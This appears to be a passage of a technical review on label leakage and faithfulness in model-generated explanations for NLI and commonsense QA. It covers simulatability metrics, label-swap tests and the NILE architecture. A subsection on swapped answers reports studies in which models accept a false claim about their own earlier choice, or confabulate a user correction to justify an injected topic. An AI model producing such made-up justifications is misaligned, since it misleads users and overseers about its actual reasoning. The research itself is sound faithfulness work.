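e-SNLI explanations often reveal the label through their grammar. Besides "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." for neutral, Camburu and colleagues found templates such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment and "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradiction. They searched for explanations within ten edits of a template and had annotators rewrite those, 11% of the dataset. This removed explanations that copied whole sentences into a template. It did not remove the phrases themselves from explanations that said something more specific, and a reader who sees "doesn't mean" can still guess neutral without knowing what the sentences were about.

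The explanations still contain much of the information about the label, since ExplainThenPredict's explanation-only network predicts it with 96.83% accuracy. That figure doesn't separate giveaway phrases from good arguments. A reader can guess contradiction from the explanation that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed, but that explanation gives a reason. A human explanation from the same dataset, "You can not infer they are at church", reveals that the label is neutral without giving a reason.

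On CoS-E, leakage usually means that the explanation repeats the answer. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the label-first model of Wiegreffe and colleagues answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". A classifier given this sentence and the three choices can easily pick the right one. The human explanation at least links eating with friends to having a good time.

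Human explanations also leak the label. When Hase and colleagues had a T5 model guess labels from human explanations alone, it was right about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and about 85% on CoS-E. They therefore don't treat leakage as a fault. An explanation that makes a strong case for a label will usually reveal the label. They wanted to know whether explanations tell an observer anything beyond the label.

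An explanation that consists only of the predicted label is as consistent with that label as possible. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) use this case in *FRAME* to check consistency scores, since a good score should rank that explanation first. They conclude that such scores can't establish faithfulness or plausibility by themselves, because the explanation that maximises consistency reveals very little about anyone's reasoning.

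### A score that adjusts for leakage

Hase and colleagues measured simulatability by training a second T5 model, the simulator, to predict the output of the model that wrote the explanation. The simulator was trained on that model's predicted labels, so it learned to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. During training, they randomly removed either the input or the explanation from some examples so that the same simulator could predict from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both.

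For each example $i$, the simulator makes three predictions. Let $a_i$ be 1 if it predicts the model's label correctly from the input and explanation together, and 0 if not. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone, and $k_i$ for the explanation alone. The effect of the explanation on this example is

$$d_i = a_i - b_i.$$

The difference $d_i$ is 1 if the explanation turned the simulator's wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it turned a right guess into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $b_i$ means an explanation gets no credit for a label the simulator could already guess from the input. The average of $d_i$ over all examples is the plain simulatability score.

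An explanation can still raise the plain score by stating the label. Hase and colleagues therefore use $k_i$ as a sign of leakage and split the examples into those that leak ($k_i = 1$) and those that don't ($k_i = 0$). They average the effect within each group and then give the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar d_0 + \bar d_1\right).$$

Here $\bar d_0$ is the average effect of non-leaking explanations, $\bar d_1$ is the average for leaking ones, and LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. The plain score weights the groups by their size instead. If a share $w$ of the explanations leak, it equals $w\,\bar d_1 + (1 - w)\,\bar d_0$, and subtracting the adjusted score gives

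$$\bar d - \text{LAS} = \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(\bar d_1 - \bar d_0\right).$$

The plain score is therefore higher than the adjusted one whenever most explanations leak and the leaking ones help the simulator more than the others do, and both conditions are common.

Here is an invented example with ten explanations, of which eight leak.

| | Examples | Right from input alone | Right from input and explanation | Average effect |
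|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 5 | 8 | +3/8 = +37.5 points |
| Not leaking | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1/2 = −50 points |
| All | 10 | 7 | 9 | +2/10 = +20 points |

Explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 90%, so the plain score is +20 points. All of the improvement comes from explanations that give the label away, and one of the two that don't give it away misleads the simulator. The adjusted score averages the changes in accuracy for these two groups, which gives (37.5 − 50)/2 = −6.25 points.

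The example also shows that a few unusual explanations can determine the adjusted score when almost all explanations leak. Here, each non-leaking explanation counts four times as much as each leaking one. If the misleading explanation had made no difference to the simulator, the adjusted score would have been +18.75 points instead of −6.25.

The choice between predicted and gold labels matters here too. *REV* (2022), which introduced another measure of explanation quality, describes both LAS and the score that Wiegreffe and colleagues used. Both subtract accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it, but the Wiegreffe score uses gold labels and does not adjust for leakage. On the Wiegreffe score, label-first explanations got −0.86 points on e-SNLI and −6.21 on CoS-E version 1.0, while explanations generated without a label got −1.63 and −12.11. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form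 Rationales* (2022) used the same measure for explanations generated without a label and found a similar −13.1 points on CoS-E.

A score of this kind can be negative even when the explanations are good. If a model predicts the wrong answer and argues for it convincingly, the observer becomes less likely to choose the gold answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that their score mixes the quality of the explanations with the accuracy of the labels. They used gold labels because many of their experiments added heavy noise to the input, which left predictions too garbled for an observer to simulate.

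### What is left after the adjustment

The most direct comparison by Hase and colleagues uses a single T5 model that predicts labels and writes explanations in separate passes. The two versions differ in whether the input for the explanation includes the predicted label. The table gives their main results, with 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted scores. The e-SNLI model trained on a tenth of the data.

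| | Simulator accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, e-SNLI | Simulator accuracy, CoS-E 1.0 | LAS, CoS-E 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 98.36% | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Model, with label | 99.97% | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Model, without label | 93.72% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |

In this table, simulator accuracy is how often the simulator predicts the model's own label from the input and explanation. The simulator missed about three of 9,824 e-SNLI predictions when the explainer was given the predicted label, and about 600 when it wasn't. Unlike the recovery test, this comparison doesn't penalise an explanation for supporting a wrong prediction. It is good evidence that giving the explainer the predicted label makes the explanation match that label, either by arguing for it or by restating it.

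The explanations look less useful once the scores are adjusted for leakage. On CoS-E, explanations written with a label made the simulator more accurate than human explanations did, but their adjusted score was 16 points lower and not distinguishable from zero. Much of their apparent usefulness came from revealing the answer. On e-SNLI, their adjusted score equals that of human explanations, but the interval runs from almost zero to more than eight. Few of these explanations avoid leaking the label, so the estimate depends on a small group. On the development set, the same model scored 2.70 ± 8.59, which is compatible with no benefit.

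Explanations written with the label still score higher than those written without it after adjusting for leakage. This held on both datasets each time Hase and colleagues retrained everything with a new random seed, which they did twice. The size of the advantage is much less certain. On e-SNLI it was 20 points in the main run but only about 8 and 7 in the other two, and on CoS-E it was roughly 6, 6 and 10.

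Part of this advantage comes from the low scores of explanations generated without the label, which Hase and colleagues trace to non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator. A model that generates an explanation without being given its predicted label can produce one that supports a different label. Supplying the label prevents many of these mismatches, which improves the score even if the explanation adds no useful information.

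Hase and colleagues also compared two systems that use explanations to choose a label. The first writes a single explanation from the input, as in the work of Rajani and colleagues, and the second writes an explanation for each possible label. The second system scored higher in all three runs on both datasets. In the main run it reached 10.32 ± 3.39 on CoS-E, where no other system that conditions its explanations on labels had a clearly positive score. So explanations written for a given label can contain useful information, though the two systems also differ in ways other than whether the explainer receives a label.

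The adjusted score depends on the simulator too. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa, another pretrained model, the score of human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with an interval that includes zero. Three of the researchers also did the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. Their results agreed fairly well with T5's on leakage (rank correlation 0.53), but less well on the effect of individual explanations (0.29). Most of the explanations that improved or worsened the simulator's predictions made no difference to the researchers' own.

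Chan and colleagues found another problem with pretrained simulators when they used the predicted label itself as the explanation. With simulators trained on predicted labels, as in Hase's method but without the leakage adjustment, the bare label raised accuracy on e-SNLI by only 9.10 points, probably because a pretrained simulator can already guess most labels from the sentence pair. The gain also differed by 33 points between examples the model had labelled correctly and those it had got wrong. With simulators that were not pretrained, the gain was 54.77 points and the difference fell to about 2.

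### Readers and leakage

Asking people which explanations are good does not seem to avoid these problems. Hase and colleagues collected 902 sets of crowd ratings on a five-point scale and checked which of the simulator's results predicted them. On both datasets, the best predictor was whether the simulator got the label right from the explanation alone, which predicted ratings better than whether it got the label right from the input and explanation together. The adjusted effect of an explanation had little relation to its rating.

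Workers preferred leaking explanations even though the instructions told them to give low ratings to explanations that only repeat the answer. The preference was small. Leaking explanations averaged 3.21 on e-SNLI and 2.58 on CoS-E, compared with 3.02 and 2.44 for the others. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a clear argument reveals its conclusion. But it means that readers may rate an explanation highly because they recognise the label in it. This could also have raised the approval rates that Narang and colleagues reported for T5.

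Hase and colleagues also tried to train leakage away. They rewarded the model when the simulator could predict its label from the input and explanation, and penalised it when the simulator could do so from the explanation alone:

$$\alpha \log p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) - (1 - \alpha) \log p(\hat y \mid \hat e).$$

The penalised term resembles what Hendricks and colleagues had rewarded in their bird system, where a description was supposed to identify the species by itself. An explanation doesn't need to identify the label by itself if its reader has the input.

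On CoS-E, one version of this training reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.58% to 75.21%. The adjusted score of the model with the label rose from −1.31 to 3.08, but this change was not statistically significant. Of the four changes in adjusted score that this version produced across models and datasets, the only significant one was on e-SNLI, where the score of the model without the label rose from −15.83 to −10.08, still far below zero.

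### Restatements that pass the adjustment

The leakage adjustment in LAS can miss a restated label. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested LAS on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that come with relevant facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts include "People can ride horses." They compared such facts with two kinds of empty explanation. One stated the answer outright, as in "The answer is True." The other combined the question and its answer into a statement, which said little more than "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."

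LAS was undefined for the outright answers because every explanation leaked, leaving no non-leaking group to average. For the statements, LAS was 0.131, compared with 0.024 for the human-written facts. The statements probably scored higher because a simulator can't always predict from such a statement alone whether the answer was true or false, since that depends on how the question was phrased. The statement then counts as non-leaking. Once the simulator is also given the question, it can infer the answer by comparing the two, and LAS counts this as a benefit of the explanation.

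Jiang and colleagues propose a measure that detects leakage in the explanation and limits its effect on the score. A small classifier first identifies the words that most directly reveal the label. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, and an evaluator learns to predict the original label without relying on anything that changes between the versions. The score is the evaluator's log-probability for the label minus that of a model that sees only the question. The human-written facts scored 0.115 and the restatements 0.043. Adding "The answer is True" to the facts hardly changed their score.

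Some label-first outputs look much like the restatements in this experiment. For example, "Having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" is the hamburger question with its answer filled in. So part of the advantage that label-first explanations keep under LAS may still come from restating the label in a form the simulator recognises only when it sees the question.

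## What the model writes when the label is wrong or swapped

When the predicted label is right, a good explanation is weak evidence about the prefix's effect, because the model might have written much the same explanation without it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares explanations that the same models wrote with and without the correct label when judging how persuasive an image is. Where the models reached the correct label by themselves, the two explanations had an average similarity of about 92% on two automatic measures. Such measures give high scores to any two texts on the same subject. Jang and Lukasiewicz's e-SNLI explanations, for example, scored about 91% against human ones on BERTScore, one of the two measures, although their BLEU score was under 30. Even so, a correct label seems to change the explanation little when the model would have chosen that label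 anyway.

A more direct test is to keep the input, swap the label and compare the explanations. If the label controls the explanation, the model will write one that supports the new label, even when that requires a false statement. If the label has little influence, the model will write the same explanation again, or one that fits either label. Training that reduces one of these opposite faults may increase the other.

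### Explanations that follow a wrong label

Jang and Lukasiewicz took pairs that their predictor had mislabelled and ran the separate explainer twice on each, once with the gold label and once with the predicted one. The gold label is neutral in these three examples.

| Premise and hypothesis | Explanation for neutral | Explanation for the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| A bird flaps its wings on the water. The duck is swimming in the lake. | "Not all birds are a duck. Flapping its wings does not imply swimming." | Contradiction: "A bird is not a duck." |
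| A person paints an image of a woman on a wall. A woman paints a portrait of a person. | "Not all images are a portrait." | Entailment: "A portrait is an image." |
| A girl in a wool hat runs and leans over an object. A man watches his daughter leap. | "The girl is not necessarily the man's daughter." | Contradiction: "A girl is not a man." |

All three explanations in the last column have the right form for their label, and only the one about the duck is false. A portrait is an image, but entailment requires the image to be a portrait. A girl is not a man, but the hypothesis doesn't describe her as one. A reader who checks only whether each explanation is true will therefore catch just one of the three errors.

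On CoS-E, the explainer often put the wrong answer into a stock sentence. One question asks how to express information without a pen or pencil. The predictor chose "write down", and the explainer wrote that "writing down is the only way to express information". For a man who used an umbrella while tanning, the predictor chose Seattle, and the explainer wrote that Seattle is the only place he is likely to use one. The phrase "is the only" fits any answer, and the explainer used it for correct answers too. Sometimes it mentioned the answer without supporting it. To explain why a sword thrust would result in "injury", it wrote that a sword "is used to protect against injury".

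Jang and Lukasiewicz infer from their e-SNLI pairs that the predictor has more problems than the explainer, because the explanations for the gold labels seem reasonable. This is a fair reading of the duck example. Given the label neutral, the explainer's output described the relation between birds and ducks correctly, so a model of the same kind could learn what the predictor got wrong. But the label also helped, because human explanations of neutral pairs often start with "Not all", and completing that phrase with birds and ducks takes little understanding.

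In the painting example, the explainer may share the predictor's weakness. The premise has a person painting a woman, and the hypothesis has a woman painting a person. Neither explanation mentions this role reversal, although it's the main reason the hypothesis doesn't follow. A developer who saw only that the neutral explanation was acceptable would miss the omission.

The explanation for the wrong label is even less useful for diagnosing the predictor's mistake. The explainer generated "A bird is not a duck", but the predictor might have gone wrong over the water and the lake instead. Jang and Lukasiewicz also show selected pairs and don't count how often each pattern occurs. They suggest comparing explanations for different labels when the predictor is unsure, which needs no gold label. But they warn, citing work on a system called LIREx, that supplying a label can lead to forged explanations.

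### Explanations that would serve either label

Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, put each possible label before the explanation and counted how many inputs got a different explanation for every label. They trained T5 models on 100 labelled examples per class and a large amount of unlabelled text. With a joint model, the explanations all differed for 76.8% of e-SNLI pairs, 89.0% of questions in ECQA (a commonsense dataset with fuller explanations than CoS-E), and only 52.0% of ComVE items. In ComVE, the task is to pick which of two statements makes no sense, so the joint model gave identical explanations for both possible answers on nearly half of the items.

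A separate explainer did better, at 97.8%, 95.3% and 69.9%, as we would expect from the two designs. The comparison is confounded because the explainer also had its own training rounds and didn't have to predict labels.

This count only detects identical texts, but two explanations can differ in wording and still give the same reason. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) shows this with an example from GPT-4. When asked to explain why a hotel review was truthful, the model pointed to its positive language. It gave the same reason when asked to explain why the review was deceptive, and either explanation looks acceptable by itself.

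Zhao and Daumé measure how far an explanation favours its label over the alternative. For a task with two labels, write $y$ for the predicted label and $\bar y$ for the other one. Their score is

$$C(e) = \log \frac{p(e \mid x, y)}{p(e \mid x, \bar y)}.$$

This is a label swap in which the explanation stays the same. The score is positive if the model would be likelier to write this explanation after its own label than after the other. Bayes' rule gives

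$$p(e \mid x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

and the same holds for $\bar y$. Dividing one by the other cancels $p(e \mid x)$ and leaves

$$C(e) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, e)}{p(\bar y \mid x, e)} - \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(\bar y \mid x)}.$$

The last term is the prior log-odds, which express how strongly the model favours its label after reading the input alone. The term before it is the posterior log-odds, which express the same preference after the model has also read the explanation. The score is the change from the prior to the posterior log-odds.

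Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the explanation raises the probability to 0.9, the odds become 9 to 1, and the score is log 9 − log 4 = 0.81. If the explanation lowers the probability to 0.7, the odds fall to 2.33 to 1, and the score is log 2.33 − log 4 = −0.54. In the second case the model still prefers its label, but the explanation counts as evidence against that label. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation inconsistent if it scores below 0 and consistent if it scores above 2. To score 2 here, an explanation would have to raise the probability from 0.8 to about 0.97.

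The experiments compute the score from the label probabilities, because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate and depends on the text's length. For a trained model, the two formulas need not agree. The experiments therefore measure whether an explanation moves the model towards the label when the model reads the explanation before answering. This is related to the effect of a label prefix but does not measure it directly.

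### How often explanations of fake reviews supported their label

Zhao and Daumé used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, half of them genuine and half fake. They tested chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 families. At first the models did little better than guessing, so they fine-tuned them on the labels, which raised their F1 scores to 93% or 94%. They then gave each model a review and the label it had predicted, and asked for the main reasons the review was truthful or deceptive, depending on the label. The prompt also contained sample explanations by GPT-4.

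The label therefore appeared twice before the explanation, once as the answer and once in the question. Still, 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's scored below zero.

These results look very different from those on e-SNLI, where Hase and colleagues' simulator could recover almost every predicted label from label-first explanations. One reason is that a T5 model fine-tuned on e-SNLI was trained on hundreds of thousands of human explanations, with phrases that differ from label to label. The review models learned labels from about a thousand reviews, and their only examples of explanations were the samples in the prompt. In one explanation, Mistral wrote that suggesting another hotel is "a practical and often truthful element", copying a sample almost word for word. That explanation scored −2.7, and Zhao and Daumé note that mentions of other hotels often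 go with a prediction of "deceptive".

The task also matters. An e-SNLI premise and hypothesis usually contain something a person can point to as the reason for the label. With fake reviews, the models couldn't tell them from real ones without training, and fine-tuning on labels gave them no practice in describing the difference. General remarks about tone or detail are then the easiest to write, and they can support either label.

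The size of the percentages may also depend on how the score treats confident models. The researchers fine-tuned for 20 passes over the training reviews, which would tend to make the models very sure of their answers. They got the posterior from a different prompt, with the explanation between the review and the answer, and the unfamiliar format alone could make a model less sure. Mistral's average score on the hotel reviews was −5.6, equivalent to dividing the odds by about 270. A model that was 99.9% sure of a label would still be 79% sure of it after a drop that large.

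A further result suggests that something like this happened. When Zhao and Daumé sampled many explanations for each review, even Mistral's highest-scoring ones averaged −2.1. It's hard to believe that a model could almost never produce a sentence in favour of its own label. They tested three wordings of the prompt and found moderate to strong rank correlations between the scores, but these correlations would stay the same if every prompt lowered all the scores. Replacing the explanation with neutral text would show how much of the drop is unrelated to what the explanation argues.

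A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, although Zhao and Daumé treat it as proof. They argue that a faithful explanation can't support a prediction and its negation equally. But a model that has already picked up a cue from the review may get no new information from an explanation that describes it, so an accurate explanation could score close to zero. The experiment is good evidence that a label in the prompt doesn't guarantee an explanation that favours it. I would not apply the figure of 62% to 86% to other tasks or to much larger models.

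### Training the explanation to depend on the label

Researchers have tried to strengthen the link between label and explanation in at least three ways. Veerubhotla and colleagues penalise an explainer that can manage without the label. During training, they sometimes replace the label with mask tokens, which carry no information, and reward the model for being uncertain about each word of the explanation. In this report's notation, the loss is

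$$L = -\log p(e \mid x, y) - \lambda\, H\left[\,p(e \mid x, \text{mask})\,\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the model considers every next word equally likely. The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.0001. They use this loss for the separate explainer, and then train a joint model on labels and explanations from the separate models. The table gives the share of inputs with a different explanation for every label.

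| | e-SNLI | ComVE | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate explainer, ordinary loss | 97.8% | 69.9% | 95.3% |
| Separate explainer, masking loss added | 99.4% | 84.8% | 96.8% |
| Joint model taught by the ordinary explainer | 86.5% | 54.8% | 93.9% |
| Joint model taught by the explainer with the masking loss | 95.7% | 74.7% | 95.8% |

The loss doesn't compare one label with another, so in principle a model could satisfy it by becoming uncertain whenever the label is masked and otherwise ignoring which label it has received. The gains in the table suggest that the models did not do this. Veerubhotla and colleagues also tried training the model to be uncertain about the human explanation when it followed a wrong label, which a model can't do if it ignores the label. The results were similar, but that version takes more computation and needs a fixed set of labels.

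Explanations that depended more on the label were not clearly more useful to an observer. In the joint model, the masking loss lowered the simulatability score on e-SNLI from 6.01 to 4.54 points and raised it only slightly on ECQA (from 17.96 to 18.19) and ComVE (from 0.73 to 0.90).

Li, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction*, connect a classifier and an explainer through their losses instead of through a prefix. The explainer receives the question and the options but not the classifier's label. A small extra layer turns the decoder's internal states into a probability for each option, $g$. The guide loss, $-\log g(y^*)$, trains these states to identify the gold answer $y^*$. Training also reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, g)$, the gap between the classifier's probabilities $p$ and $g$.

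The guide loss targets the gold answer, so it does nothing to make an explanation fit a wrong prediction. Li and colleagues found this mismatch among their errors on Chinese medical exam questions. In one case the classifier chose levofloxacin tablets, while the explanation discussed aspirin, which was related to the correct answer. They suggest that the explanations may lean towards the correct label. When they removed the term that links the two models, the share of gold answers that a classifier could recover from the explanations fell from 39.67% to 38.01%, a difference of four questions out of 242.

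Zhao and Daumé train directly on their consistency score, using direct preference optimisation. This method takes pairs of texts, one preferred and one not, and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. They sampled 80 explanations for each training review and its predicted label, ranked them by score, and took the preferred texts from the top of the ranking and the others from the bottom. The standard loss for an explanation $e^+$ preferred to $e^-$ is

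$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(e^+ \mid x, y)}{p_0(e^+ \mid x, y)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(e^- \mid x, y)}{p_0(e^- \mid x, y)}\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The average scores before and after were:

| | Mistral | Llama-2 | Yi-1.5 |
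|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | −5.6 → −0.5 | −3.9 → 2.7 | 1.3 → 5.1 |
| Product reviews | −6.5 → −3.7 | −4.4 → −1.8 | −1.7 → 0.1 |

Zhao and Daumé report these changes as improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%. Percentages are misleading for a score that can be negative. The 292.3% is Yi-1.5's rise of 3.8 points on hotel reviews, and the percentage looks large because the score started at 1.3. The 43.1% is Mistral's improvement on product reviews, where the average explanation still counted against its label after training. Llama-2 had the largest rise in points, 6.6. Only two of the six averages ended above 2, the threshold for consistency.

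Some of the gain may come from leakage. Stating the label in the explanation raises the probability a model assigns to that label, so the training rewards restating it. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation after training begins "The review is truthful for the following reasons" and scores 2.0, while the one from before training starts with the reasons and scores −2.7. In another example, the model also starts by naming the label only after training. Two examples are too few to show how common this was.

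The faithfulness test is harder to pass by restating the label. A student model learns from 10 or 20 reviews, each with the original model's prediction and explanation, then predicts the original model's labels for new reviews without explanations. Students that learned from the more consistent explanations had F1 scores 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than those that learned from the earlier ones. The 9.7-point difference was for Yi-1.5 on product reviews, where scores with 10 examples varied widely between training runs.

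The higher scores show that the explanations became better teaching material, but not that they describe the original model's reasons. The original model labels about 94% of reviews correctly, so a student that learns to spot fake reviews will also predict that model's labels well. An explanation that names a real sign of a fake review would help the student even if the original model had never used that sign.

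### Whether false justifications become more convincing

None of these studies separately measured how fluent the explanations of wrong labels were, but examples from Veerubhotla and colleagues show how their content can change. In one example, two boys in athletic jerseys wash their hands in a public restroom, and the hypothesis is that they were playing soccer. Without the masking loss, the model explained both neutral and contradiction by writing that boys can't be washing their hands while playing soccer, which suits contradiction but not neutral. With the masking loss, it gave a sensible explanation for neutral, that jerseys don't prove the boys are playing, but an absurd one for contradiction, that boys can't wear athletic jerseys and play soccer at the same time.

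In another example, the task is to pick the statement that makes no sense, either that bats can fly perfectly or that bats can ride bicycles. Without the masking loss, the model wrote "bats cannot ride bicycles" for both answers. With the loss, it explained the wrong answer by writing "bats cannot fly". Veerubhotla and colleagues accept that this reasoning is wrong but consider the behaviour desirable in a system that has to explain why it made a prediction.

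That view makes sense if the explanation is meant to expose mistakes. Any reader can tell from "Bats cannot fly" that the prediction is bad, while an explanation about bicycles would leave them unsure what the model had chosen. The view makes less sense when readers can't check the claim. In the medical example, the mismatch between levofloxacin and aspirin was a warning, and an explainer that followed the label more closely would have replaced it with an argument for the wrong drug.

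Fluency does little to help readers tell the difference. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares four styles of explanation written for candidate answers. The styles were about equally fluent, with perplexities between 45 and 60 and reading levels between 9.9 and 11.2 school grades. They differed much more in how strongly they supported the answer, with average entailment probabilities from 0.489 to 0.695. When explanations depend more strongly on their labels, the more likely danger is that a false explanation, already fluent, will also fit its label more closely.

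### Swapped answers in recent models

Sampling can swap a label without a researcher intervening. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a game in which a model "secretly" picks a number, replies only "DONE" and later has to reveal the number. If the system always takes the most likely token until the final answer and samples only there, every run is in the same internal state up to that point. The answers can still differ, so nothing in that state determined which number a run would reveal. Similarly, a classifier that gives two labels about equal probability can output either one from the same state, and the explanation then continues from whichever label was sampled.

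The closest large test on recent chat models, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), swaps the model's answer after the model has given it. Wu had 15 models choose the better of two responses and justify the choice, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", then after the swap praised it for directly addressing the user's request.

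The models could look back at their original choice and reasons, which makes this swap easier to resist than a swapped prefix. When Wu had them first give only their choice, without reasons, four models accepted the swap significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always noticed the swap. Models were also more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. People do no better on a similar task. Wu showed 50 participants the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 trials. Unlike the models, however, the participants could not see the original pair.

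Researchers can also insert the opposite answer into the model's own output. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that recent frontier models sometimes return to their original answer, often without reporting that they had not written the inserted text.

A swap can also take place inside the network. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose user had asked for a haiku about a quark. After the researchers injected the concept "antibiotic" into the model, it wrote in its reasoning that the user had first asked about a quark and later corrected this to antibiotics. The model made up this correction to justify the swapped topic, even after a warning about the true one, and then wrote the haiku about antibiotics.

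Explanations of ordinary wrong predictions don't always follow the label so completely. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares the words in explanations with the evidence used by simple classifiers whose workings are visible. When a language model's prediction was wrong, its explanation mentioned more words that those classifiers associated with competing labels. This could mean that the input still influences the explanation despite the label, or that models make more mistakes on texts with mixed evidence, where any explanation would probably mention both sides.

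A large enough model may also decline to argue for a label. *EVADE* (2025) asked several models to explain each possible label of a natural language inference pair. A Llama model with about 70 billion parameters sometimes replied that the context didn't support the statement and so "there are no explanations for why the statement is true". The small trained explainers couldn't decline, because every example in their training data paired a label with an explanation.

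## Writing an explanation for every label and then choosing

For the bird and the duck, Jang and Lukasiewicz's explainer wrote a sensible explanation for the right label and a false one for the wrong label, so comparing the two showed which label to prefer. A classifier can make this comparison part of its prediction. One model writes an explanation for every possible label, and a second model reads the explanations and picks a label. The explanations can then influence the prediction, which is impossible when the label is final before the explanation is written.

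### Three generators and a processor

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE because they thought that in both of the usual orders, the explanation is not the reason for the label. In a label-first system, the explanation need not match whatever led to the prediction. In ExplainThenPredict, the generator has to work out the label before it can explain it, which Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) call an "early decision" in *PINTO*. The explanation's wording then reveals the label, and the second network only has to recover it. NILE's three generators can't make an early decision, because each one writes an explanation for its own assigned label whatever the input.

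The three explanations go to an explanation processor, a RoBERTa model with about 125 million parameters, which gives each label a score. The label with the highest score becomes the prediction, and NILE presents the explanation written for that label. Write $e_y$ for the explanation written for label $y$. In the simplest design, called Independent, the processor scores each explanation by itself, using the same weights every time:

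$$s_y = w \cdot F(e_y),$$

where $F$ turns the text into a vector. Kumar and Talukdar hoped this score would represent how true the explanation is.

A false explanation can also be informative. If the entailment generator can do no better than "A dog is a cat", that suggests contradiction. The Aggregate design therefore computes two values for each explanation, $V^+$ for evidence in favour of its label and $V^-$ for evidence against it, and combines them:

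$$s_{\text{ent}} = \log\left(\exp V^+(e_{\text{ent}}) + \exp V^-(e_{\text{con}})\right), \qquad s_{\text{con}} = \log\left(\exp V^+(e_{\text{con}}) + \exp V^-(e_{\text{ent}})\right).$$

The larger term dominates each sum, so a good explanation for entailment or a bad one for contradiction is enough to raise the entailment score. The neutral score is just $V^+(e_{\text{neu}})$, because a bad explanation for neutral doesn't favour either of the other labels. The last design, Append, joins the three explanations into one text, with the label names in front, and lets the processor compare them freely.

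Kumar and Talukdar also varied the processor's input. In NILE-PH, the processor receives only the explanations. In the full version, it also receives the premise and hypothesis. In a control called NILE:post-hoc, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier predicts the label from the premise and hypothesis, and the system then presents the explanation from the generator for that label, so the explanations have no influence on the label.

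If the processor is shown the original sentences, it can recognise $e_{\text{ent}}$ as an entailment explanation by its form, ignore its argument, and judge from the sentences alone whether the premise entails the hypothesis. To discourage this shortcut, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples with mismatched explanations. For a pair whose gold label is entailment, the processor was trained to score the pair's own entailment explanation above entailment explanations chosen at random from other pairs.

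The table gives label accuracy on SNLI and on MultiNLI, on which none of the systems trained.

| | SNLI test | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc control | 91.49% | 79.29% |
| Sentences and explanations, Append | 91.12% | 77.07% |
| Sentences and explanations, Aggregate, with mismatched examples | 90.91% | 72.94% |
| Explanations only, Append | 88.11% | 61.33% |
| Explanations only, Independent | 84.13% | 54.95% |
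| ExplainThenPredict, rebuilt with the same pretrained models | 86.22% | 56.11% |

The control is the most accurate. Accuracy falls as the design makes the processor rely more on explanations, and it falls much further on MultiNLI, where the generated explanations are worse.

We can't tell from the human ratings whether this loss of accuracy brought any benefit. On the first 100 SNLI test pairs, the control and the Aggregate version with mismatched examples each got 90 labels right, and annotators accepted an average of 81.4 explanations from each. Both systems take their explanations from the same three generators, so they present the same sentence whenever they predict the same label. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether it influenced the prediction.

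### Removing and shuffling the explanations

Kumar and Talukdar tested this influence by changing the processor's input. They removed the explanations, removed the sentences, or replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. These are the accuracies on the SNLI development set:

| | Full input | No explanations | Explanations only | Explanations from other pairs |
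|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Aggregate | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| Append | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Independent, with mismatched examples | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| Aggregate, with mismatched examples | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

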